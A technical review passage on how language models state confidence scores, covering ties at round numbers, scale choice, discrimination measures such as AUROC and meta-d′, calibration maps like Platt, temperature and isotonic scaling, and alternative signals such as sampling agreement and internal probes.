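The prompt's wording probably explains the collapse. The model had to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, without reasoning or explanation, but there was no answer above. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses the same ten categories in a separate step, after showing the model the question and its earlier answer. No one has tested whether categories would have spread out the scores of Cacioli's models.

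### Ties in six larger models

Dai and Wang counted individual values, which gives a better idea of ties. They asked six models to answer three sets of questions and give an integer confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The sets were 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The sampling temperature was 0, so decoding was effectively greedy. The table gives averages over the three sets.

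| Model | Most frequent score | Its share | Share of the top three scores | Distinct values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

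Compression can give many answers the same score. If Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 68.4% of its answers at 100, two answers drawn at random will both score 100 about 47% of the time. Only 79% of the answers scored at 100 were right, so the tied answers include both right and wrong ones.

The middle 90% of each model's scores spanned no more than 12 points of the scale, so most of the 15 to 28 distinct values were rare.

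### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also varied the scale to see whether a different one would yield better scores. They measured discrimination with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory. To calculate it, they chose a threshold and found the share of correct answers above it, H, and the share of incorrect answers above it, F:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding position on a standard normal curve. If 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones are above the threshold, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. A score that doesn't separate correct from incorrect answers gives a d′ of zero. Dai and Wang call this value meta-d′ and divide it by a second value, which they call d′, to get an efficiency ratio. The table gives averages over the six models and the older Llama 3 8B.

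| Scale | Meta-d′ | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

Every model did better on the 0–20 scale than on the usual 0–100 scale. ECE also fell by 0.02 to 0.04 for each of the six main models, while accuracy hardly changed. In smaller checks, the advantage persisted at higher sampling temperatures and with two other prompts.

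The improvement is small, however. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal variances, raising meta-d′ from 1.51 to 1.59 would increase AUROC by about 0.01. The comparison with the two coarsest scales is also uneven. Dai and Wang converted all scales to the range from 0 to 1, then used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. On a scale from 0 to 5 or 0 to 10, only the top value exceeds 0.9, so the measure does not capture differences among the lower values.

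Raising the lower end of the scale, so that it ran from 60 (no confidence) to 100, lowered meta-d′ for every model, and the models kept giving scores near 100. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of the scores were still multiples of five, and up to 21% were clearly outside the permitted range.

### Two problems in Dai and Wang's figures

The efficiency ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, shows how much of the information a person uses for a task is also reflected in their confidence. In signal detection theory, d′ describes how well the person performs the task itself, such as telling whether a faint tone was present. Meta-d′ describes how well their confidence separates their correct responses from their incorrect ones.

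Dai and Wang calculate both quantities in the ratio from the shares of correct and incorrect answers above a confidence threshold, and the two differ only in where that threshold lies. If the thresholds are the same, the ratio is 1 for every model, however poor its scores. A ratio of 0.92 for GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't mean that its confidence captures 92% of the available information. Meta-d′ alone is still a meaningful measure of discrimination, so the comparison between scales should rest on it.

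The other problem is with the AUROCs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported AUROC is 0.79, but it cannot exceed 0.57 if the other figures are right. The model gave 68.4% of its answers a score of 100, 79% of those answers were correct, and its reported overall accuracy is 78%. Its most frequent score is also the highest on the scale, so the ceiling derived earlier from the shares of correct and incorrect answers at the top applies.

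Averaging could in principle cause such a contradiction, but the separate results in Dai and Wang's appendix rule this out. They give the following ceilings for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Questions | Answers scored 100 | Accuracy at 100 | Overall accuracy | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1% | 83% | 82% | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 69.2% | 79% | 75% | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA | 69.8% | 75% | 70% | 0.64 |

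These ceilings average 0.62, and rounding in the published figures cannot explain the difference between that and 0.79. Qwen3-30B, the other model that most often wrote 100, has the same problem, since its reported AUROC of 0.74 is above its ceilings of 0.66 to 0.71.

Other figures are inconsistent too. The overall accuracies in the main table are two to four points higher than the average accuracies across the three sets. The reported entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the values, is too low. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMLU, the shares of the top scores imply at least 1.4 bits, but the appendix gives 0.98.

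It isn't possible to tell from the published figures which of them are wrong. Cacioli measured an AUROC of 0.765 for the same model, using a different sample of MMLU questions and a different prompt. This suggests that the AUROC of 0.79 is plausible and that the share or the accuracy at 100 may be wrong. If so, the ties in Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores do less damage than the table suggests. The finding that models tend to give a few round numbers is more secure, since Xiong and colleagues also observed it, but the exact shares need to be checked against the individual responses.

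### Do verbal probabilities keep their order?

All these studies infer order from the correctness of answers. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested order more directly by giving models pairs of cases in which one should clearly be more likely than the other. For example, a loan applicant with a stable job and a good credit history should be more likely to be approved than one with only the stable job. The models chose from seven phrases ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

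He and colleagues compared 7,680 such pairs, using three sizes of Qwen3 and five sets of questions on topics including loans, share prices and everyday reasoning. In 87.6% of the pairs, the stronger case received a phrase at least as high as the weaker one's. The rate ranged from 80.8% for the smallest model on share prices to 94.2% for the largest on everyday reasoning.

The phrase "at least as high" makes this result less impressive than it looks, because ties count as consistent. A model that always answered "likely" would score 100%. If a model chose its phrases at random, its score would be

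(1 + the sum of the squared shares of the phrases)/2

If ties count as passes, answers that contain no information would score 57% with seven equally frequent phrases, and 83% with one phrase used 80% of the time and two others used 10% each. The result of 87.6% shows that reversals were fairly uncommon, but its significance depends on how often the models repeated a phrase. A stricter test would report ties separately.

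The pairs were also hypothetical cases whose outcomes the model had to predict. A model may be able to rate two good signs above one without being able to detect its own mistakes. He and colleagues needed only the first ability, because their method uses the phrases to learn how much each factor contributes to a decision.

### Why the scores bunch together

Dai and Wang suggest that models tend to produce certain number tokens because those tokens were common in their training text. When two of the models they tested were about to write a score on the usual scale, they put 92% and 94% of the probability of the five most likely tokens on multiples of five. Those probabilities correlated closely with how often the models wrote multiples of five.

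The correlation is weak evidence about the cause. A model's token probabilities determine what it writes, so any explanation of the scores would predict the correlation. The tests with unusual scales are more convincing, because we wouldn't expect a model that simply expressed its confidence to favour multiples of five between 3 and 38. But a preference for round numbers explains only why models write 95 instead of 94, not why they write 95 instead of 35, which is also a multiple of five.

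Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people express confidence. People rarely answer a question and add that they are 35% sure, so training text would contain mostly high numbers. This would explain why the scores are round and near the top of the scale, but Xiong and colleagues inferred it from the resemblance between the models' scores and human habits and did not test it.

Another possible cause is post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer assured answers, the model may learn to sound assured. Comparing a model before and after this training would test the idea, but Cacioli had to drop a hypothesis of this kind from the April study because the base version of Llama 3 did not state a confidence. Post-training does not always make scores uninformative, since the AUROCs in the larger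 comparison ranged from chance to 0.81.

The score may also depend more on the question than on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) had eleven models answer the same question several times and checked whether the confidence changed with the meaning of the answer. They tested ten methods of obtaining a score, including verbalized confidence. Most of the methods gave similar scores to answers with the same meaning, as they should, but distinguished poorly between answers with different meanings. In the earlier example, such a method would give "1869" and "1859" nearly the same score.

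A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why the usual measures can fail to detect this defect. They assigned each question a probability of being answered correctly, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and used that probability as the score for every answer to the question. The score does not depend on the answer's content, yet it is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83. It ranks easy questions above hard ones but cannot help a user choose between two answers to the same question.

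This kind of insensitivity produces ties between rival answers, but it doesn't explain why so many scores are 95, since the scores in the simulation cover the whole scale. For scores to cluster at 95, the model would also have to treat nearly all questions as easy, or convert different levels of confidence into the same few numbers when it writes them.

### What written scores reveal about internal information

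Greedy decoding, the last step in producing a written score, can give two answers the same score even when the model's probabilities over possible scores differ. Suppose a model is about to write its confidence in two answers. For the first, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "95" and 0.4 to "100". For the second, it assigns 0.6 to "95" and 0.4 to "70". Greedy decoding writes 95 both times, but someone who can read the probabilities could still use the difference.

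Researchers have found signs of such hidden differences. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared written confidence with token probabilities for the same answers and found that written confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. In the worst failures, the model spread its probability over several possible first tokens and often answered incorrectly, but still stated high confidence. In Cacioli's seven small models, the answer's token probabilities also predicted almost nothing about the written score. But a written score that hardly varies leaves little to predict, so this result alone doesn't show that the two signals disagree.

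Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct, provide more direct evidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where written confidence was near chance. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that activations encode calibration and verbalized confidence in directions at right angles. A model could therefore contain information about its accuracy without using it to choose the confidence it states. But a probe learns from labelled answers, so its success shows that researchers can extract this information but doesn't show that the model could report it if asked differently.

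The written scores do contain some information, but it is visible only in aggregate. When Cacioli averaged the seven small models' confidence on each question, the average correlated with the question's difficulty at 0.50. In the DeepSeek distillation, confidence also tended to be lower when the reasoning was longer, even after Cacioli controlled for difficulty.

The same model can also distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones when asked one way but not another. Cacioli asked 20 large models to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong ones, yet both models' numerical scores on MMLU had AUROCs of 0.77. By contrast, three Gemma 3 models' decisions to keep or withdraw answers tracked correctness well enough to pass the screen, but their numerical scores had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. Across the 20 models,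 success with one method was practically unrelated to success with the other. The two tests used different questions, which may account for part of the difference, but a saturated score under one prompt is poor evidence that a model has no information about its errors.

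## Experiments that rescale language-model confidence

Researchers have fitted calibration maps to the confidence scores of dozens of language models. Calibration error usually fell by more than half, while AUROC barely changed. Some of the rescaled scores were then useful for making decisions, but others conveyed little beyond the model's overall accuracy. ECE can be close to zero in both cases, so evaluating these experiments requires other measures too.

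### Prompting compared with rescaling

In an early experiment, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) combined better prompts with temperature scaling. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They prompted the models for either a single answer with a probability, or two or four guesses with a probability for each, from which they kept the guess with the highest stated probability. They took the idea of requesting several guesses from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The table gives ECE for GPT-3.5.

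| Prompt | SciQ, raw | SciQ, after temperature scaling | TruthfulQA, raw | TruthfulQA, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.234 | 0.084 | 0.389 | 0.256 |
| Two guesses | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.361 | 0.115 |
| Four guesses | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.203 | 0.189 |

On SciQ, asking for four guesses lowered ECE to 0.065 without any labelled answers, which left little for temperature scaling to correct. On TruthfulQA, the best result came from combining two guesses with a fitted temperature. On TriviaQA, ECE with one guess was already 0.068, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.076. This can happen because the fitted temperature minimizes log loss, not ECE.

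Tian and colleagues measured discrimination by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, this area fell from 0.545 with one guess to 0.485 with two and 0.455 with four, although ECE improved at each step. The scores did not necessarily rank answers less well, because the area also depends on how many answers are right, which can change with the prompt. Still, choosing the prompt by raw ECE would have lowered accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

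In a later experiment on medical images, rescaling reduced calibration error far more than prompting did. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight vision-language models on questions about X-rays and other scans. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average ECE of verbalized confidence on open-ended questions was 0.419. Asking for several guesses lowered it only to 0.356, and step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.042. On closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.243 to 0.038.

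The size of this improvement depends on how the scores are binned. With bins that hold equal numbers of scores instead of bins of equal width, the calibration error on closed questions fell from 0.243 to only 0.109. When most scores fall into one or two wide bins, errors in opposite directions cancel inside each bin, which makes ordinary ECE too low. Small bins are noisy, which pushes the equal-count estimate up. The true error after Platt scaling probably lies between the equal-width and equal-count estimates.

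### Where one temperature falls short

Tian and colleagues also let the models choose from a list of phrases, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". One method converted these phrases into probabilities using a survey in which 123 people had said what such phrases meant to them. The other used each phrase's observed accuracy on held-out questions, which amounts to histogram binning with one bin per phrase.

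On TruthfulQA, the average ECE over the five models was 0.349 with the survey's probabilities, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.283. Using each phrase's observed accuracy instead lowered it to 0.098. On these questions, answers that a model calls "likely" may well be wrong more often than right, and no temperature can move that phrase's probability below 50%. However, using the observed accuracies also reduced the area under the accuracy-coverage curve for four of the five models. For Claude 2, it fell from 0.530 to 0.446. Giving each phrase its own value can change the order of the phrases, and noisy estimates from held-out questions can make that order worse.

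Shen tested the limits of a single temperature on eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and gave a whole-number confidence with each answer. Shen fitted the calibration maps on 200 questions from each set and tested them on the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions.

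In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. A calibration map fitted to those labels would have reflected the models' preference for the first option as well as their knowledge. To fix this, Shen shuffled the options, which lowered the score for always picking the first to 24.8%.

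The table shows five of the 22 combinations of model and question set, followed by the averages over all 22.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Raw ECE | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.283 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ARC | 75.0% | 0.554 | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
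| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Average of all 22 | 55.9% | 0.538 | 0.343 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.122 |

Gemma 3 1B answered about a quarter of ARC questions correctly, but its confidence scores averaged about 94%. Temperature scaling worked best at the highest temperature allowed, 100, which moves nearly every score to just above 50%, still about 25 points above the model's accuracy. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which can lower the scores to match the accuracy, so it removed almost all of the calibration error.

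The temperature search ended at 100 in eight of the 22 combinations. Shen reports that all eight have an ECE within one percentage point of the theoretical floor, 0.5 minus the accuracy. Based on the published accuracies, this is true of five, while the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above the floor. Stated confidences of 100% may explain the excess. If the software clips them to 0.999999, a temperature of 100 lowers them only to 53%, not 50%.

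All three methods made ECE slightly worse for Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, although Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every row. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations. Most of these differences are too small to matter, because an accuracy of 91.8% estimated from 200 questions has a standard error of 1.9 points. The comparison slightly favored temperature scaling, since Shen chose each temperature to minimize ECE on the calibration questions instead of log loss.

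Larger models had better raw calibration because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, not because they expressed more doubt. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in all 22 combinations of model and question set. The best temperature therefore depends on how hard the questions are for each model. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Shen also compared shared and separate temperatures on the 14 combinations where the fitted temperature stayed below the limit of 100. The average ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one for each question set, and 0.072 with one for each model on each question set. A temperature borrowed from another model is therefore of little use, even on the same questions.

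### Good calibration with and without a useful ranking

The AUROCs in Shen's experiment ranged from 0.468 to 0.655. Platt scaling left them unchanged because its fitted slope was positive in all 22 combinations. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, which had an AUROC of 0.516, the rescaled scores are probably all close to 25%. A user then knows how often the model is right but has almost no help deciding which answers to trust. Higher accuracy does not solve this problem. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the same questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.509. Shen could certify a threshold as keeping the error rate below 20% for only three of the 22 combinations.

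Isotonic regression calibrated slightly better than Platt scaling on average, but it merged most of the distinct confidence levels. In the worst cases, it gave every answer the same probability.

Rescaling helped more where higher raw scores tended to go with correct answers. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, discussing olympiad mathematics problems. Each copy repeatedly proposed an answer in private, with a confidence score from 1 to 100, and the most confident copy wrote the next message to the group. The 23,391 proposals with a readable answer had an average confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 52%. Jiang and colleagues split the problems in half, fitted a calibration map on each half, and applied it to the other. The last row of the table gives every proposal the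 same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 | 79.0% |
| After temperature scaling (T = 4.35) | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 | 58.0% |
| After isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 | 51.8% |
| Constant 51.8% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 51.8% |

The raw scores had a worse Brier score than the constant, despite their AUROC of 0.721. After isotonic regression, their Brier score was 0.042 better than the constant's, which is roughly their resolution because hardly any calibration error remained. Temperature scaling kept the same ranking but was only 0.008 better than the constant, because it left the average confidence six points too high and pulled the scores closer together. The isotonic ECE of 0.008 is partly an artifact of the binning, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and it was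 between 0.028 and 0.047 when each bin held the same number of scores. The improvement in Brier score is better evidence because it doesn't depend on bins.

Isotonic regression also made the thresholds meaningful. Three quarters of the proposals had a raw confidence of at least 70%, and 59% of those were correct. After isotonic regression, a threshold of 70% kept 14% of the proposals, and 91% of those were correct. An operator could have selected much the same proposals by raising the raw threshold, but would have needed labelled answers to know how far to raise it.

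Even this score was of little help in choosing between rival answers to the same problem. The most confident proposal was correct 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a random one and 54.9% for picking a correct proposal whenever there was one. The copies usually agreed or were all wrong, so the choice often made no difference. When a round contained both correct and incorrect proposals, the correct one had the higher confidence in 57% of comparisons on average, with ties counted as one half. Differences between easy and hard problems must therefore explain much of the pooled AUROC of 0.721, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. Calibration with a strictly increasing map could not have improved the choice, because the same proposal would still have ranked first.

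Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 4 31B and with multiple-choice questions from biology.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Raw ECE | ECE after isotonic regression | Raw AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 59.3% | 72.9% | 0.167 | 0.023 | 0.637 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 49.1% | 87.9% | 0.438 | 0.008 | 0.537 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 49.1% | 83.9% | 0.443 | 0.001 | 0.440 |

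Gemma's confidence on mathematics had the lowest ECE after rescaling, although its raw scores ranked answers worst. Their AUROC was 0.440, which means wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Isotonic regression raised the AUROC to 0.530 because it pools scores that are in the wrong order, but reversing the raw scale would have raised it to 0.560. Choosing the most confident copy's proposal gave a correct answer 36.2% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a random choice.

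### Adding a second signal to the map

The medical experiment tested an ordinary calibration map and one with an extra input, so it shows how much of the improvement can come from each. For verbalized confidence on open-ended questions, the three mid-sized models had AUROCs of 0.710, 0.614 and 0.603. Platt scaling changed none of them, and isotonic regression changed them by at most 0.006.

Byun and colleagues then added a measure of whether the answer depends on the picture. Vision-language models sometimes give an answer that is plausible for the question but has no basis in the image. To detect this, the researchers generated ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy that still showed the same medical findings. They compared the two sets of answers and computed a hallucination score h, which is higher when the answer is more likely to lack a basis in the image.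 The calibrated confidence is then

calibrated score = σ(a·c + b·h + d)

where c is the raw confidence. This is Platt scaling with one added feature, and b came out at zero or below in every fit.

AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models and both verbalized and sampled confidence. The average gain was largest for verbalized confidence on open-ended questions, at 10.1 points. In that setting, InternVL3 8B's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.742. Sampled confidence gained less, probably because counting repeated answers already captures some of the same information.

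On closed questions, the hallucination score was much less informative, and for one model it lowered the AUROC of verbalized confidence from 0.558 to 0.547. Replacing it with the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" raised AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.063 for InternVL3 8B. Which second signal was useful therefore depended on the question format.

The enlarged map calibrated about as well as ordinary Platt scaling. All of the gain in discrimination came from generating twenty additional answers for every question, and a comparison based only on calibration error would not have shown this gain. Labelling took little work by comparison, as the results stabilized with 100 to 200 labelled examples.

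### Does Platt scaling destroy resolution?

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, draw a less favourable conclusion about Platt scaling. They asked language models to rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness, formality and hate speech. A rating counted as correct if it was within a set distance of the human rating. The models also stated how confident they were that each rating was correct.

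Platt scaling and beta calibration reduced average ECE across nine datasets to between 0.01 and 0.04. But the rescaled scores clustered near the base rate, the overall share of correct ratings. Wang and colleagues call this a resolution collapse and write that it "destroys the model's discriminative resolution". They recommend temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking.

Like temperature scaling, a Platt map with a positive slope preserves the ranking of the scores. If the slopes in this experiment were positive, the two methods gave the same AUROC and risk-coverage curve. A negative slope would have reversed the ranking but kept the information in the scores.

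When the raw score only weakly predicts correctness, a correct calibration map should produce outputs near the base rate. Suppose a model's ratings are correct 20% of the time, and it states 70% confidence for half of them and 90% for the other half. The ratings at 70% are correct 18% of the time, and those at 90% are correct 22% of the time, so Platt scaling outputs 18% and 22%. This narrows the gap between the scores from 20 points to 4, which was already the gap in accuracy, and leaves AUROC unchanged at 0.53.

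In the same example, temperature scaling would draw the scores even closer together. Both stated confidences are above 50% and both accuracies are far below it, so the log loss keeps falling as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 100, the outputs are 50.2% and 50.5%. Their Brier score is 0.252, compared with 0.160 for the Platt outputs.

Platt scaling had a lower Brier score than temperature scaling in all 16 of Wang and colleagues' combinations of model and confidence measure, although they argue that Platt scaling does damage that shows up as high Brier scores. Brier scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.215 with Platt scaling and from 0.220 to 0.258 with temperature scaling. A constant confidence of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the accuracy. Most of the temperature-scaled confidences scored about 0.25, which suggests that the fitted temperatures had pushed them close to 50%.

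For one model, Ministral 8B, the averages allow a rough test of how much information the raw verbalized confidence contained. After temperature scaling, this confidence had an ECE of 0.339 and a Brier score of 0.251. If the scores were all near 50%, the model's ratings were correct about 16% of the time. Giving every rating the base rate of its dataset would then have produced a Brier score of at most 0.135, and Platt scaling produced 0.133. The raw confidence therefore apparently contained almost no information for Platt scaling to destroy. A firmer answer would need the AUROC of the raw scores in each dataset, or the resolution term of the Brier score.

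The concern is still reasonable for a researcher who filters data at a fixed confidence. A rule that keeps only scores above 90 will keep nothing if Platt scaling moves every score to around 20%. In a case study, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to rate sentences from the minutes of the US central bank as favouring tighter or looser monetary policy, then related the ratings to changes in consumer prices. The estimated coefficient was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with all the model's ratings. Keeping only ratings with a confidence above 90 reduced it further, to 0.0261. A strictly increasing map would not have changed which groups of sentences a threshold could select, so calibration alone could not have made this filter choose better ones. At most, it would have shown that the confident ratings were not very reliable.

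Wang and colleagues also tried an alternative to Platt scaling, training a smaller classifier on GPT-5-nano's ratings and confidence scores. Averaged over the nine datasets, the classifier had an ECE of 0.228 and a Brier score of 0.248, compared with 0.023 and 0.161 for Platt scaling of GPT-5-nano's own confidence. The comparison is inexact because the smaller classifier makes its own ratings, which may be right more or less often than GPT-5-nano's, but it gives no reason to avoid Platt scaling.

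### A constant can have a perfect ECE

ECE is least informative when nearly all cases have the same outcome. In Mullick and Tüzün's study of memory stores, the stores covered only 35 of 588 questions (5.95%). When the model saw a summary of the store, its raw estimates of coverage had an ECE of 0.1741. Isotonic regression lowered this to 0.0146, and Platt scaling, also called a logistic map, lowered it to 0.0029.

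A constant estimate of 5.95% for every question has an ECE of 0.0000, which is better than even an ECE as low as 0.0029. Mullick and Tüzün therefore used the constant estimate as their baseline. Its Brier score was 0.0560, and the rescaled estimates scored 0.0519, an improvement of 7%. Selective risk, the error rate among the predictions that a system keeps, fell from 0.0615 to 0.0373.

The estimates were more useful than their small lead in the Brier score suggests. After isotonic regression, 134 questions had a probability above the base rate, and the stores covered 24 of these, or 18%. They covered only 11 of the other 454, or 2.4%. This ranking would help someone find covered questions, and a constant prediction cannot provide it. A default threshold of 50% would have classified every question as uncovered, because no rescaled probability was above 37.5%.

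The same problem affects how to read Shen's results at ordinary base rates. An analyst could ignore the confidence scores and assign every answer a confidence equal to the accuracy observed on the 200 calibration questions. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, if the calibration and test questions were random samples from the same source, chance differences between them would give this constant an expected ECE of about 0.026, compared with the 0.030 that Platt scaling achieved.

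Over all 22 combinations, the expected ECE of such a constant is about 0.027, half the 0.055 that Platt scaling averaged. The fall in average ECE from 0.343 to 0.055 is therefore not evidence that the models' confidence scores contained useful information. The constant's lower ECE does not make it a better choice, though. ECE adds up chance errors in every bin, which favors a constant because it uses only one bin. For the better models, the constant would also discard a ranking with an AUROC of up to 0.655.

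### What to report besides ECE

The most informative addition to these experiments is a constant baseline, which gives every answer the same confidence. An analyst can fit it to the same labelled answers as the calibration map and report its Brier score next to that of the rescaled scores. If the two Brier scores are nearly equal, the map has mostly learned the overall accuracy. The reliability and resolution terms of the Brier score then show whether a poor result comes from a bad scale, which another map might repair, or from confidence scores that do little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

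The analyst should report AUROC before and after rescaling, counting ties as one half. An unexpected change can reveal a negative slope, merged score levels or scores pooled from several rescaling maps. If users will choose between answers to the same question, the analyst should also measure how often the correct answer has the higher confidence, since Jiang and colleagues found a large difference between that figure and the pooled AUROC. The number of distinct scores and the share of answers at the most common score show how finely a threshold can divide the answers. The report should also include coverage at a stated error rate, which summarizes these results in a number an operator can use.

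Reporting the fitted parameters takes little space and helps readers interpret the results. A temperature at the edge of the search range usually means that temperature scaling cannot make the necessary correction, and the sign of the Platt slope shows whether the map preserved the order of the scores. Readers also need to know the type of bins, the clipping value and the number of labelled answers. All measures should be computed on answers that were not used to fit the map, with confidence intervals that treat repeated answers to the same question as a group.

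## Signals that still carry the order, and experiments that use them

If a model gives a confidence score of 95 to both a right answer and a wrong one, no calibration map can separate them. But the model may have processed the two answers differently before it wrote the score. In that case, a signal from an earlier stage, or asking the model another way, could rank the right answer above the wrong one. If nothing in the model distinguishes the two answers, only outside information such as a web search can help.

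### Three signals on the same questions

One way to find out where the order went is to collect several signals about the same answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg did this in October 2026 in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics problems, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They compared these signals:

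- **Verbal confidence.** The model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and a fixed table turned the label into a probability.
- **Sampling agreement.** The model answered each question ten times, and the score measured how far the answers agreed.
- **An internal probe.** A linear classifier read the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

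Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set. The table compares the three signals on the 842 test questions for which all were available.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

An analyst who chose by ECE would have picked verbal confidence, which had half the resolution of sampling agreement. The models answered 28.2% of these questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 28.2% would have a Brier score of 0.202. Verbal confidence improved on this by 0.031 and sampling agreement by 0.056.

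The real difference in resolution between sampling agreement and verbal confidence is probably larger. Each combination of model and question set had its own calibration map, so differences in accuracy between combinations add to the resolution of every signal, even one that is constant within each combination. Without this shared part, sampling agreement would have more than twice the resolution of verbal confidence.

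The 842 questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations, and the comparison uses a follow-up run that Ghosh and colleagues designed after seeing the registered results. The registered run compared the signals on different questions, and its three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, with no reliable difference.

The probe's result needs more caution. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether the ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual, not whether an answer was correct. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in the question. At the first layer where the probe became useful, this classifier did at least as well in 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. The probe's best layer always beat the classifier, but Ghosh and colleagues included only combinations where it did. Some of what the probe detects, such as an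 obscure subject, may therefore be visible in the question's wording. Such a signal can help an operator rank questions, but it is not evidence that the model has assessed its own knowledge.

The same models often behaved less confidently than their stated scores implied. Ghosh and colleagues also gave them a choice between answering, for one point if right and minus two if wrong, and passing for zero. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

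Written probabilities sometimes preserve the order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared a probe with the probabilities written by EF-8B, a forecasting model. On the main test set, their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the written probabilities, but the ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the written probabilities. A calibration map could therefore supply most of what the probe added on that set. On questions from Al Jazeera, however, the AUROC of the written probabilities fell to 0.587.

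### What happens before the model writes a number

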